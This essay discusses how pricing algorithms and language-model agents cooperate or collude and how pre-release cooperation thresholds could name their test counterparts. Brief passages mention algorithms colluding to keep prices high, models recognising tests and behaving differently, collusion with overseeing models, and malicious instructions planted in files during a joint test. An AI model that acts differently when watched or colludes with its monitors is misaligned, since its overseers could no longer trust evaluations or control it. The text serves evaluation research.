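Software can also raise prices when only one seller has the better technology, and without learned punishment. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected more than 3.5 million hourly price observations for over-the-counter allergy medicines, including Claritin and Zyrtec, from five large online retailers that update their prices at different intervals.

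The fastest retailers could change prices within hours, while others changed them once a day or once a week. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. The faster retailers also changed their prices in response to price changes at the slower ones, which suggests that they used automated rules based on rivals' prices.

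An example shows how a rival's speed can affect prices without any agreement between sellers. Two shops sell the same medicine. If a shop adds p euros to its cost and its rival adds r, the shop sells 40 − 10p + 10r packs a day. Its most profitable markup is 2 + r/2 euros.

If both shops set prices once a week at the same time, each does best with a markup of €4 when the other also chooses €4. Now suppose one shop gets software that instantly picks the most profitable reply to the other's price. The slow shop, which still sets its price weekly, knows that if it chooses a markup of p, its rival will choose 2 + p/2. The slow shop's daily sales become 60 − 5p, and its profit, p(60 − 5p), is highest at a markup of €6. The fast shop replies with €5.

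| Slow shop's rival | Slow shop's markup | Rival's markup | Slow shop's daily profit | Rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets prices weekly | €4 | €4 | €160 | €160 |
| Responds instantly | €6 | €5 | €180 | €250 |

The slow shop has the same costs, customers and aim in both cases. It raises its price because it no longer expects a price cut to win many customers, since the rival would follow at once. Both shops earn more, with the fast one gaining most, and customers pay higher prices. This result depends on the slow shop anticipating its rival's response. If it kept its markup at €4, the rival's software would set €4 too, and nothing would change.

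Brown and MacKay's more general model lets firms choose both how often to reprice and what rule to follow. It also predicts higher prices without collusion. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that regulators who look only for collusion will miss this harm, because a single firm with a superior algorithm can start it.

The 10% and 30% gaps may partly reflect differences in delivery, costs and customer loyalty, any of which could let one retailer charge more, so they don't show what would happen if a slow retailer bought faster software. The evidence that fast retailers respond to slow ones supports the model more directly, although it doesn't show how much of the gaps the model explains.

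The effect also depends on the rule a program follows. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online sellers, found that firms cut their prices by about 17% when they started using automatic repricing tools, and market prices fell by almost 10%. Some tools, however, used a "resetting" strategy that regularly raised the price to encourage competitors to do the same. When a seller adopted this strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. The average effect across all repricing tools would therefore depend on how common each kind was.

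### Claude agents trading real goods

Pricing programs set prices, while language-model agents can also look for trading partners and haggle with them. In Anthropic's pilot study *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded belongings such as a snowboard and a broken folding bicycle for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and told an interviewing model what they wanted to buy or sell. The agents then looked for partners and negotiated on the company's messaging system, and no human could intervene.

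The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Random assignment meant that employees did not choose their model, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of the petrol-station study.

Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers. Part of this $5.55 gap probably reflects differences in the items sold. When the researchers compared prices for the same item, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, and an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller. Both differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. These estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have been better at finding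 good ones.

A seller's result therefore depended on the buyer's model as well as its own. Opus still ranked above Haiku both as a buyer and as a seller. But the statistical analysis gave each side's model a fixed effect on the price, so it could not have detected whether Opus's advantage as a seller depended on which model was buying.

Instructions mattered less than they did in the laboratory games. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on whether it sold an item, or on the sale price once the researchers accounted for higher asking prices. People also didn't seem to notice that a weaker model had cost them money. They rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair.

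The only deals employees carried out were the 186 from one of the all-Opus runs, worth just over $4,000 in total. They didn't learn until after the survey that the deals in the two mixed runs wouldn't be carried out. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so their agents probably met fewer hard bargainers than they would in a public market.

All the agents also came from one company, which may have made it easier for them to agree. In laboratory negotiations, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that models generally closed more deals with opponents from their own series. GPT-4o, for example, did so in four of five market types, though GPT-4o mini was an exception. The number of deals in an all-Claude market may therefore overstate how many the same agents would make with other companies' models.

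### Comparison with laboratory results

The petrol-station results broadly match laboratory simulations, in which learning algorithms can learn to keep prices high by punishing rivals that undercut them. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game agreed to keep prices up within three rounds, whereas margins in Germany took about a year to rise. But those sellers were all copies of one model, so the game did not test what happens when only one seller is an algorithm. The German data include that case, and it is the one in which margins did not rise.

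*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), an experiment with human participants, is harder to reconcile with the German results. Participants chose at the start of each repeated market game whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Prices were higher in the first game when adopters had to hand over control, but they fell in later games, and the experiment found only limited evidence that the algorithms encouraged collusion. German margins instead rose after a delay. Participants could reconsider after each game, whereas many German stations seem to have left their software running. Neither study tests whether this explains the difference.

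The results on market size fit those of Willis and colleagues, who found that cooperation survived better in smaller groups. Resetting strategies raised prices in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, and the largest effects in Germany came from markets with two or three stations. In a small market, each seller has more influence over the others' profits, so it has more to gain from getting them to follow a price increase.

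None of these field studies reproduces the main result of the strategy tournaments, in which a change of opponents made a different strategy the winner. To look for such a reversal, researchers would need to identify at least two programs and observe each against several kinds of rival. The petrol-station study cannot do this because the programs are unknown. Pricing is also an unusually simple form of interaction. A station can see every rival's price and respond with a single number, but an agent negotiating a contract also has to judge whether its counterpart is telling the truth.

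## What a fixed numeric threshold can say before release

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before knowing which agents it will meet. A numeric threshold seems to simplify the decision, because the developer only has to compare the model's score with a figure chosen in advance. Such a figure would normally appear in the developer's safety framework, which states which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model seems too dangerous. The current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta contain no threshold for cooperation, so every cooperation threshold below is an invented example.

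### Thresholds in current frameworks

Most thresholds in these frameworks describe in words what a dangerous model could do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its threshold for automated AI research also includes numbers. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. These numbers describe effects on research, not test scores. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it relies on written arguments for safety instead.

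OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical levels of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chooses score thresholds for its automated tests in advance, which it calls "indicative thresholds", but the framework does not publish them. Crossing one is only part of the evidence that an internal group of company leaders weighs before making a recommendation to senior management, which decides.

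On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, given test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI described the level in words, as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

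Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also describes its "Critical Capability Levels" in words. It adds "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may be getting close to one. These can draw on expert judgement as well as test results, and the framework gives no figures for them.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company updated in April 2026, publishes the most test scores of the four. Its overall risk levels are descriptive, but several numeric checks help to decide whether a model reaches them or has adequate safeguards:

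- **Cybersecurity:** A model stays at the lowest risk level if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and runs harder tests.
- **Biological weapons:** A model above the lowest level must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time against a typical set of attacks on its safeguards.
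- **Loss of control:** Once a model has certain abilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours, it must score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour.

Meta calls the biological and loss-of-control figures illustrative and may revise them.

Other developers differ in how much they rely on numbers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the evaluation organisation METR, notes that xAI and Magic emphasise quantitative benchmarks much more than most. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, risk levels should be "measurable", which may encourage more developers to publish figures.

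None of the four frameworks names the agents a model should be tested with. Three discuss other models, but not in a way that would let a tester choose counterparts. Meta may examine risks that arise when a model works in combination with others. Google DeepMind expects faster AI research to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, not from one model alone. OpenAI lists collusion between an AI system and the models that oversee it as a research topic.

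### What "90% cooperation" leaves out

Suppose a developer requires a model to cooperate at least 90% of the time. Two testers could apply this rule to the same model and reach opposite verdicts, because the rule doesn't specify six things that affect the score.

| Missing part | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| Game | Most models in *CoopEval* defected almost every time in one-off games but often cooperated in repeated ones. |
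| Counterparts | Tit for tat cooperates in 100% of its moves with cooperators and 10% with defectors. |
| Group size | In one shared-resource game, Gemini's "Collective" programs did well in groups of 4 but reached only half of the possible welfare in groups of 64. |
| Share of seats | The Diplomacy agent DORA scored 11% alone among six SearchBots, but six DORAs averaged 16.5% each with one SearchBot. |
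| Measure | A player who contributes nothing to a shared pool has a cooperation rate of zero, even if the group reaches its target. |
| Aggregation rule | A model that always cooperates with nine kinds of partner and never with a tenth has an average of 90% and a worst case of 0%. |

A fuller version, based on the collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues studied, might read:

*In the ten-round game, at 10% and 90% risk, the model takes one seat in a group of six. Copies of one other model take the remaining five. The model plays 30 games with each of four named partner models. With every partner model, its own average contribution must be at least 18 units, which is 90% of an equal share.*

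The testers would also have to record each partner model's prompt and version. But the rule now gives a definite result that another team could check, and anyone who thinks the partners are unrealistic can see which ones to dispute.

Published thresholds can leave out the rule for combining results. Meta's 40% threshold for attacks could apply to each attack separately or to all of them together. Suppose a model refuses 70% of dangerous requests under one attack and 20% under another, with equal numbers of requests. It passes if testers average the results, which gives 45%, but fails if it must meet the threshold under each attack.

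### How much change a verdict can survive

A verdict holds in every population if the model's score is on the same side of the threshold with each kind of counterpart. If the score is above the threshold with some kinds and below it with others, testers can still calculate how much the population could shift before the verdict might change.

Let V be the model's average score in the test and k the threshold. Let R be the gap between its highest and lowest scores with any one kind of counterpart. If different counterparts replace a share d of the test population, the average can change by at most d × R, because no replacement can change the result of a match by more than R. The verdict is therefore safe if

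d < |V − k| / R.

Tit for tat scores 100% for cooperation in a population of unconditional cooperators, 10 points above a 90% threshold. It scores 10% with defectors, so R is 90 points. It would still pass only while defectors replaced less than a ninth of the population, about 11%. With a 50% threshold, it would pass until defectors replaced five-ninths. An unconditional cooperator scores the same with every counterpart, so its R is zero and changing the mix can't affect whether it passes.

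The calculation has the same limits as testing against every kind of counterpart, and R must cover all the counterparts the model could meet. In larger groups, a small change in the population can also greatly change how often a particular combination of partners occurs.

### A false pass and a false alarm

A false pass occurs when a model meets the threshold in the test but would miss it with the counterparts it interacts with in use. A false alarm is the reverse. The collective-risk game results include an example of each.

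Suppose a rule requires groups containing the model to reach their target in at least 90% of games, and the testers fill every seat with copies of the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite passes with 100%. With one Qwen player in the group, however, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games (37%). If Gemini is used in such groups, the test result wrongly indicates that it meets the threshold.

A small share of Qwen players would be enough to reverse the verdict, so a developer could predict 97% of the population correctly and still get it wrong. The success rate drops by 63 points when a Qwen player joins a group, so the overall rate falls below 90% once about 16% of groups contain one. If each of Gemini's five partners comes at random from a population of Gemini and Qwen players, that happens when Qwen makes up about 3.4% of the population. This assumes that groups with several Qwen players do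 no better than groups with one.

Claude Haiku 4.5's groups succeeded more often than Gemini's with the same partner. This is a useful difference between the models, even if Gemini's own behaviour did not change when its groups failed. A pass based only on copies would not show this difference.

The fuller rule requires an average contribution of 18 units with every partner model. GPT-5.6 Luna fails it because it contributed an average of 10.5 units with five Grok players. That failure would be a false alarm if Luna's counterparts after release are mostly copies of itself, since it contributed an average of 19.9 units with copies in the test.

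Luna's low contribution may not have harmed the group. Grok players contributed about 35 units each when playing with copies of themselves. At that rate, five of them would contribute 175 units, but the group needs only 120. The rule penalises a model for keeping money that the group did not need. A rule based on group success would avoid this false alarm, but it would also pass a model that never contributes, as long as its partners contribute enough.

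### Why developers cannot fix the population in advance

Choosing more realistic counterparts would reduce both kinds of error, but a developer cannot know the whole population before release. The developer can test a model against its own older models and its competitors' public ones, but it usually has no access to competitors' unreleased models or to the agents that other companies build for private use. Even after release, the population may be hard to observe, as it was with the pricing software at German petrol stations.

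Release also changes the population by adding copies of the model. If copies come to make up a share s of its counterparts, the model's average score becomes

V(after) = (1 − s) × V(others) + s × V(copies),

where V(others) is its average with the existing counterparts and V(copies) is its score with a copy. If tit for tat enters a population of defectors, its cooperation rate is 10% at first but 55% once half of its counterparts are copies. A model's score can therefore depend on how well it sells.

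The petrol stations show why a small trial can miss such effects. In markets with two stations, average margins rose only when both had adopted the software. If stations adopt independently, both will have the software in 1% of these markets when a tenth of all stations have adopted it, and in 25% when half have. A trial with few adopters would therefore include almost no markets where both stations had it.

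The other agents also change. Their developers update them, and people and learning programs adapt to a new model's habits. In the Overcooked experiments, people learned to work around their artificial partners. Adaptation can also be hostile, as when researchers trained opponents to beat the Go program KataGo. Releasing a model lets others practise against it for the first time.

The companies and people who deploy a model then change its prompts and goals. In the collective-risk game at zero risk, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped contributing when told in the prompt that only its own payoff mattered. If two customers give different instructions to agents running on the same model, the agents follow different policies. V(copies) then depends on the instructions on both sides, so it is not a single number.

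Existing frameworks have rules for some of these changes. OpenAI requires a new assessment if a significant change in how it offers a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means the old assessment no longer reasonably applies. Meta presumes that a model with minor changes, such as added tools, keeps its original risk level. Both rules cover changes to the developer's own model, so a competitor's update would not trigger either.

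More promisingly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, requires the company to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold. A change in counterpart agents could be one of those conditions. Meta also plans to monitor how the wider AI ecosystem develops and to update its framework at least once a year. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its framework to better reflect the environments in which future models operate.

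### Prompts and tools also affect single-agent scores

A defender of numeric thresholds could reply that context affects every AI test. A model may solve more programming problems with better tools, or behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Developers already acknowledge this. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of capabilities as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than the company expects. If dependence on context made a threshold useless, most existing thresholds would be useless too.

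This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abandon thresholds. Single-agent and multi-agent tests both need clearly stated conditions and a sample of the situations in which people will use the model. But capability tests have an advantage because they look for the most a model can do. Testers can give the model the best available tools and many attempts, and one genuine success shows that it has the ability. If they are unsure whether they have found the limit, they can treat the model as more capable than its score suggests.

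A cooperation rate has no similar limit to look for, because a policy such as tit for tat has no single true level of cooperation. Developers cannot simply rely on the rate against the worst counterpart either, since a low rate there may be sensible self-protection. Meta's limits for honesty and misaligned behaviour are closer to a cooperation threshold than its hacking test is, because they concern what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

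Counterparts also react to what the model does, whereas a fixed prompt does not. In the ten-round match, for example, tit for tat cooperates 100% of the time with another tit-for-tat player but only 50% of the time with mistrust, which differs only in defecting on the first move. A test that varied only the wording of the prompt would not reveal this effect of the counterpart's first move.

Finally, releasing a model changes its counterpart population but not the questions in a fixed benchmark. Misuse is an exception to this contrast, because attackers can study a released model's safeguards and look for ways around them. Anthropic says it cannot make guarantees in a landscape of "continually adaptive attackers".

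Meta's biological-weapons criterion comes closest among the four frameworks to a numeric threshold with stated counterparts. The typical set of attacks stands in for the attackers, and Meta commits to listing those attacks in its reports and explaining why it chose them. A cooperation threshold would need a similar list of agents, which would become outdated just as a list of attacks does when attackers find new methods.

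### When behaviour is the same with everyone

A fixed threshold is sound if the model behaves the same way with every plausible counterpart, as the strategies "always cooperate" and "always defect" do. Evaluators don't need to predict who the counterparts of such a model will be.

This consistency can lower an agent's own score, however. In the ten-round match, an agent that guarantees 90% cooperation scores 1 point against a defector, which scores 46. Grok 4.20 was the only model in the collective-risk study whose contributions did not depend mainly on its partners, and it earned the least when each model played in a group of its own copies. A high threshold for cooperation may therefore favour models that are easy to exploit.

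Another measure may be more stable without this drawback. Tit for tat's cooperation rate varies with its counterparts, but it never defects first. If there are no accidental moves, it would pass a rule against defecting first in every population, and it could still protect itself. Whether a strategy's behaviour counts as "the same" across populations thus depends partly on what testers measure.

To show that a model meets a threshold with every kind of counterpart, testers need separate results for each kind, since an average can hide a failure with a rare one. They also need enough games with each. A model whose true success rate with some counterpart is below 90% has less than a 5% chance of succeeding in 29 independent games in a row, so 29 straight successes are fairly good evidence that it meets a 90% threshold with that counterpart.

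The number of tests grows quickly with group size. With five models to choose from, the collective-risk game has 126 possible combinations of five partners. Playing 29 games with each would take 3,654 games for a single model at one level of risk, nearly as many as the 3,950 that Huynh and colleagues played in their whole study. Testers could skip some combinations if they had evidence that the results would be similar.

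The counterparts should include agents trained to exploit the model, because KataGo's results against ordinary strong players did not reveal its weakness. Testers also need to vary the prompts and the length of the interaction. Even then, the results may not apply in real use if the model can tell test counterparts from real ones. Meta's threat scenarios include this kind of failure, where a model's performance in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use.

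Knowing why a model's behaviour stays the same would be stronger evidence than a long run of good results. One safeguard OpenAI describes is designing a system so that the model lacks the access it would need to cause harm. For example, software that blocks every payment above $100 does so whether the other party is honest, hostile or a copy of the model. But the block limits only what the agent itself can do, and the agent might still persuade a counterpart with a higher limit to pay on its behalf.

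## Pre-release tests that state their counterparts

Safeguards such as a block on large payments can ensure only a few kinds of cooperative behaviour. For the rest, a developer that wants a numeric threshold can require a minimum score with stated counterparts. There are at least five ways to do this, and they suit different decisions.

| Design | What testers run | What they report | Decision it supports |
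|---|---|---|---|
| Reference population | A set number of games with each counterpart on a published, weighted list | The weighted average | Whether a model does at least as well as its predecessor or a rival |
| Worst result | The same games | The lowest score and the counterpart that produced it | Whether to add a safeguard or rule out some uses |
| Share curve | Groups in which the model fills one seat, then two, and so on up to all of them | The score at each number of seats | How widely and how fast to release the model |
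| Harm limit | Matched groups, with either the model or a baseline agent in the same seat | The change in the other players' payoffs | Whether others need protection from the model |
| Selection by payoff | Games in many mixes, then a simulation in which users copy successful agents | The agents that survive and how well they do together | Whether the market or platform needs extra rules |

### The same scores under different rules

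Suppose an agent buys supplies for small businesses. It passes the test if at least 75% of its negotiations end in a deal that both sides keep.

| Counterpart | Score | Expected share of counterparts in use |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | 95% | 10% |
| Rival developer's new model | 85% | 20% |
| Older, cheaper model | 70% | 60% |
| Aggressive bargainer | 54% | 10% |

The plain average is 76%, so the agent passes. Its worst result is 54%, so it fails under a worst-case rule. The older model's large share pulls the average weighted by expected shares down to 73.9%, so the agent fails on that measure too. But if the agent sells well and copies of it come to make up 15% of its counterparts, with the others keeping their relative proportions, the weighted average rises to just over 75% and the agent passes.

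All of these calculations are correct, so a developer that sees the scores before choosing a rule can pick the one that gives the verdict it wants. The developer should commit to the rule, the weights and the pass mark in advance.

### Averages and worst cases

A reference population is best for comparisons, such as between this year's model and last year's. But the average can hide a serious problem. The buying agent would pass if judged by a plain average, although almost half of its negotiations with the aggressive bargainer fail.

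Reporting the worst result exposes the bad pairing, but that result depends on which counterparts the testers included. Adding a counterpart can lower the worst score but never raise it, so a developer has a reason to keep the list short. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July, similarly notes that the worst behaviour found in any safety test is only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. Its example is GPT-4o in April 2025, when OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how readily the model agreed with users, even about harming themselves.

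Chance also affects a worst-case rule more than an average. If a model's true success rate is 90% with each of 20 counterparts and it plays 30 games with each, it has a 78% chance of scoring 80% or less with at least one. Testers can reduce these false alarms by replaying the worst pairing with fresh games before they decide.

### From one seat to all of them

A share curve shows what happens as a model becomes more common in a group. Huynh and colleagues collected the data for such curves in their 1,500 mixed games, which covered every split from one seat to five for each pair of models.

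Success rates for mixed groups can be far from a straight line between the ends of the curve. A straight line between the results for six Gemini players and six Qwen players gives a success rate of about 84% for five Gemini players and one Qwen player, but that group succeeded only 37% of the time.

Willis and colleagues propose using their mixtures of cooperative and selfish programs as a pre-release test, with 200 samples of each mix. They argue that groups should at a minimum do well when most of the programs are cooperative, and that ideally welfare should decline gradually as selfish programs replace cooperative ones. In their collective-risk game, Claude's groups needed about 40% cooperative programs to do well, GPT's about 45% and Gemini's about 50%. A developer could base its threshold on this percentage instead of on a score.

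A curve for groups can also be turned into a forecast for a whole population. If copies make up a share s of the population and groups of six form at random, the model's average score is

V(s) = Σ C(5, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(5 − k) × v(k + 1), summed over k = 0 to 5,

where v(k + 1) is its score when it fills k + 1 seats and C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of its five partners are copies. Even when s is 50%, only one in 32 of the model's groups consists entirely of copies. A test that fills every seat with copies therefore measures about 3% of what the model will encounter.

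The forecast fails if copies tend to meet one another, for example because one company uses the same model in several departments. Each curve also covers only one kind of partner.

A developer would naturally use a share curve to limit how many copies of a model work together until more evidence is available. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, Anthropic's service for managed agents already has a hard limit on how many agents can run at once in a session. Such a limit works within one developer's platform, but it does not stop a hundred separate customers from using the same model in one market.

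### Limits on harm to other players

Melting Pot proposed reporting how the background players fare. A harm limit also requires comparing their payoffs with what they would have earned alongside a baseline agent.

In the collective-risk game at 90% risk, the baseline might be an agent that contributes an equal share. Suppose the tested model replaces it and contributes nothing. If its partners contribute exactly their own shares, the group misses the target and each partner's expected payoff falls by 18 units. If the partners contribute enough to reach the target without the model, their expected payoffs don't change.

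A harm limit would therefore probably avoid the false alarm over GPT-5.6 Luna, but testers must include some partners that need help.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of partners, because almost any model looks harmless next to a baseline that contributes nothing. Testers also have to decide which losses count, since a company that wins a contract fairly still leaves its rivals worse off. And they have to decide who counts as a player, since sellers that agree to keep prices high would stay within a limit that ignores customers' losses.

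Huynh and colleagues also recommend reporting the best welfare the game allows and any contributions made after the outcome is settled. Late contributions matter because a harm limit does not count waste that falls on the model's own user.

### Results after selection by payoff

All of these tests describe a population at one moment. Simulating selection by payoff adds a guess about how the population will change. Willis and colleagues intend the simulation mainly for people who design systems in which many agents interact, and see the share of cooperative programs as a test for model developers.

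That division makes sense because whether a model spreads depends on which rivals are available. A poor result is therefore weak grounds for blocking that model, and a better reason to add a reputation system, a way for agents to communicate, or limits on what they can do. Willis and colleagues say that their simulation shows which mixes a population tends towards but not how long it will take to get there. It leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and its results change with how strongly users respond to payoffs. In the collective-risk study, changing the population size was enough to change the winner, so testers should report a range of simulations rather than attach a pass mark to one.

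### Who chooses the counterparts

A developer that picks its own test counterparts can pick easy ones. An independent evaluator has less reason to pick easy ones but knows less about the product's likely customers. The developer could document the counterparts it expects, and the evaluator could then decide the final list, including some the developer would prefer to avoid.

Publishing the list of counterparts lets other people repeat the test and object to unrealistic choices, but it also lets developers train for the test. The evaluator could instead publish the kinds of counterpart and their weights, keep the individual agents secret, and release each set of agents when it is replaced. Even then, a model may recognize that it is being tested. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that the evaluation company Apollo Research could not draw reliable conclusions about the alignment of Claude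 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A scripted counterpart that makes the same offer every time may be an especially obvious clue.

Human counterparts are expensive, and language models may be poor substitutes for them. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared human groups of 2 to 17 players with same-sized groups that mixed Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models were more volatile than people and more inclined to act. Newer models may differ less from people, but testers would need to check this with human participants. A small study could show whether candidate models rank in the same order when tested with model counterparts as with human ones.

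Pre-release tests can easily include rival developers' public models. Unreleased models are harder to include, because companies want to protect them and the results may embarrass one side. A trusted evaluator could host both companies' models and publish only the results they had agreed in advance to release. Developers have already shared some testing tools. Anthropic's Petri, in which one AI agent builds scenarios to test another, was used in a joint exercise with OpenAI and in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. But sharing a tool is a smaller step than putting two companies' unreleased models in the same negotiation.

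### The cost of testing combinations

Ten models can form 5,005 distinct groups of six if a model may fill several seats and seating order does not matter (C(10 + 6 − 1, 6) = C(15, 6)). The model under test appears in 2,002 of these groups. Supporting a 90% threshold takes 29 games per group when every game succeeds, so testers would have to run 58,058 games. With six players and ten rounds per game, that is about 3.5 million decisions to test one level of risk with one prompt.

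Share curves require far fewer games because they leave out all 1,956 groups that contain the model and at least two different partners. Pairing the model with each of nine possible partners in five mixed splits gives 45 groups, and a group made up only of copies of the model makes 46. At 29 games per group, the total is 1,334 games. Testers should add a random sample of the omitted groups to look for unexpected results.

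Predicting agents' answers might further reduce the amount of testing needed. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fitted simple rules for how agents change their answers after hearing from others, then applied them to a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On new questions, the rules predicted the agents' next answers with a balanced accuracy of about 80%. This suggests that testers could ask fewer questions. It does not show that they could skip testing other mixtures of agents, because the paper fitted and tested the rules on the same group with the same network of connections.

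Long-running tests take more resources for each combination of agents. *Emergence World* (2026) places ten agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and 120 tools. The researchers ran four worlds with a single model each and a fifth with a mixture of all four, keeping everything else the same. This is the right comparison for finding population effects, but with one world per condition, it is hard to tell an effect of the mixture from chance variation between runs.

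### When a result should expire

A conditional result applies only while the agents in use resemble those in the test. The developer can therefore give it an expiry rule along with its pass mark. A result might lapse when any of these things happens:

- a listed counterpart's share moves outside the range that the testers covered;
- counterparts of unlisted kinds exceed a set share;
- a listed model receives a major update;
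- a year passes without a new test.

How much change in the counterpart population to allow depends on the agent's margin over the pass mark. The buying agent's plain average is 1 point above the pass mark, and its scores with different counterparts differ by up to 41 points, so replacing about 2.4% of the test population (1/41) could turn the pass into a fail. If the pass mark were 60%, the margin would be 16 points, and the agent could still pass with up to 39% of the population replaced, as long as its scores with the new counterparts stayed within the tested range.

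To apply the rule, the developer has to know which agents the model meets. It would need counts of interactions by counterpart model and version, group sizes, the share of counterparts that are copies of the model, and the broad type of instructions on each side. It would also need outcomes, including negotiations that broke down, to check that the scores still hold. The amount of data is not the main difficulty, since a random sample of 1,000 interactions can estimate a 10% share to within about 2 percentage points.

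Identifying the counterparts is harder. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that sites can verify their origin. Such signatures help with counting agents but do not reveal the agents' instructions. Many agents exist only for a single task, which makes lasting identities impractical, and some operators will not want to be identified. Evaluators should treat unidentified counterparts as a separate category. If unidentified counterparts make up more than 2.4% of the buying agent's interactions, nobody can confirm from usage data that the buying agent's narrow pass still holds.

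### What official and research bodies recommend

The most detailed advice on staged testing comes from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that tests before release cannot by themselves support confident assurances about a group of agents. They recommend four stages:

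1. simple simulations that test coordination and trade-offs;
2. realistic tests in full isolation from the outside world;
3. a small pilot with extra safeguards and human oversight;
4. full deployment with monitoring.

Each stage checks the assumptions of the one before, and a discrepancy should halt progress until someone has explained it. Reid and colleagues warn that the close supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear when people supervise less closely.

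They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor. With a factor of 5, for example, a 2% failure rate becomes 10% for planning purposes. This allows for some lack of realism but not for counterparts missing from the simulation. Gemini's failure rate with copies of itself was zero, which no factor can raise, but its groups failed 63% of the time with one Qwen player. The guidance covers organisations that control all the agents involved and can at least list the counterparts, so it is not enough for an agent that deals with strangers.

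The companion report to the Singapore Consensus covers a wider range of settings and sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One principle, "validated deployment", is to set criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent that reflect its autonomy, its abilities and the sensitivity of its work. The report notes that the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST includes performance thresholds in go/no-go decisions, but it concludes that a single approval is not enough. Under another principle, "multi-agent stability", companies that deploy agents should test how they behave together, even if each has passed its own safety tests. The report gives no reference population or pass mark for these tests, and acknowledges that practice is less mature for groups than for single agents.

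The main Singapore AI Safety Institute report recommends that evaluators document the system version, the environment and interaction, the task, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect test behaviour to risk. A list of counterparts would fit under "interaction", and evaluators would be less likely to omit it if the report explicitly asked for it.

Other official guidance recommends the same general sequence. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to test agents before deployment, introduce them gradually and keep monitoring them. Its May update added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks. Conventus Law's summary, *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, says the tests should cover groups of agents as well as individual agents. *Careful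 adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other countries' cyber agencies, also recommends thorough testing, gradual deployment and continuous monitoring, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

Governments' joint tests do not yet follow this advice. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on work by participants from eight countries and the European Commission. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, each of two models worked alone on tasks with simulated tools. Some files contained malicious instructions, which is a useful test of security, but the instructions in a file do not change when the model refuses. The exercise aimed to improve testing methods, and adding a second agent that can respond would be a natural next step.

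### The case for a simple number

A regulator may reasonably prefer one imperfect score to separate scores for different counterpart populations. A single score is easy to understand, small companies can afford to test for it, and developers cannot argue for months about how to weight the results. Each extra test condition also gives developers something else to manipulate.

The collective-risk results offer some support for this view. If every model had to reach the group's target in 90% of games with copies of itself, Qwen would fail, because it did so in only 2%. If that kept Qwen out of use, it could not cause Gemini's groups to fail. A crude rule applied to every model would then have improved the population for the models that passed. Conditional tests miss this benefit because they treat the counterparts as fixed.

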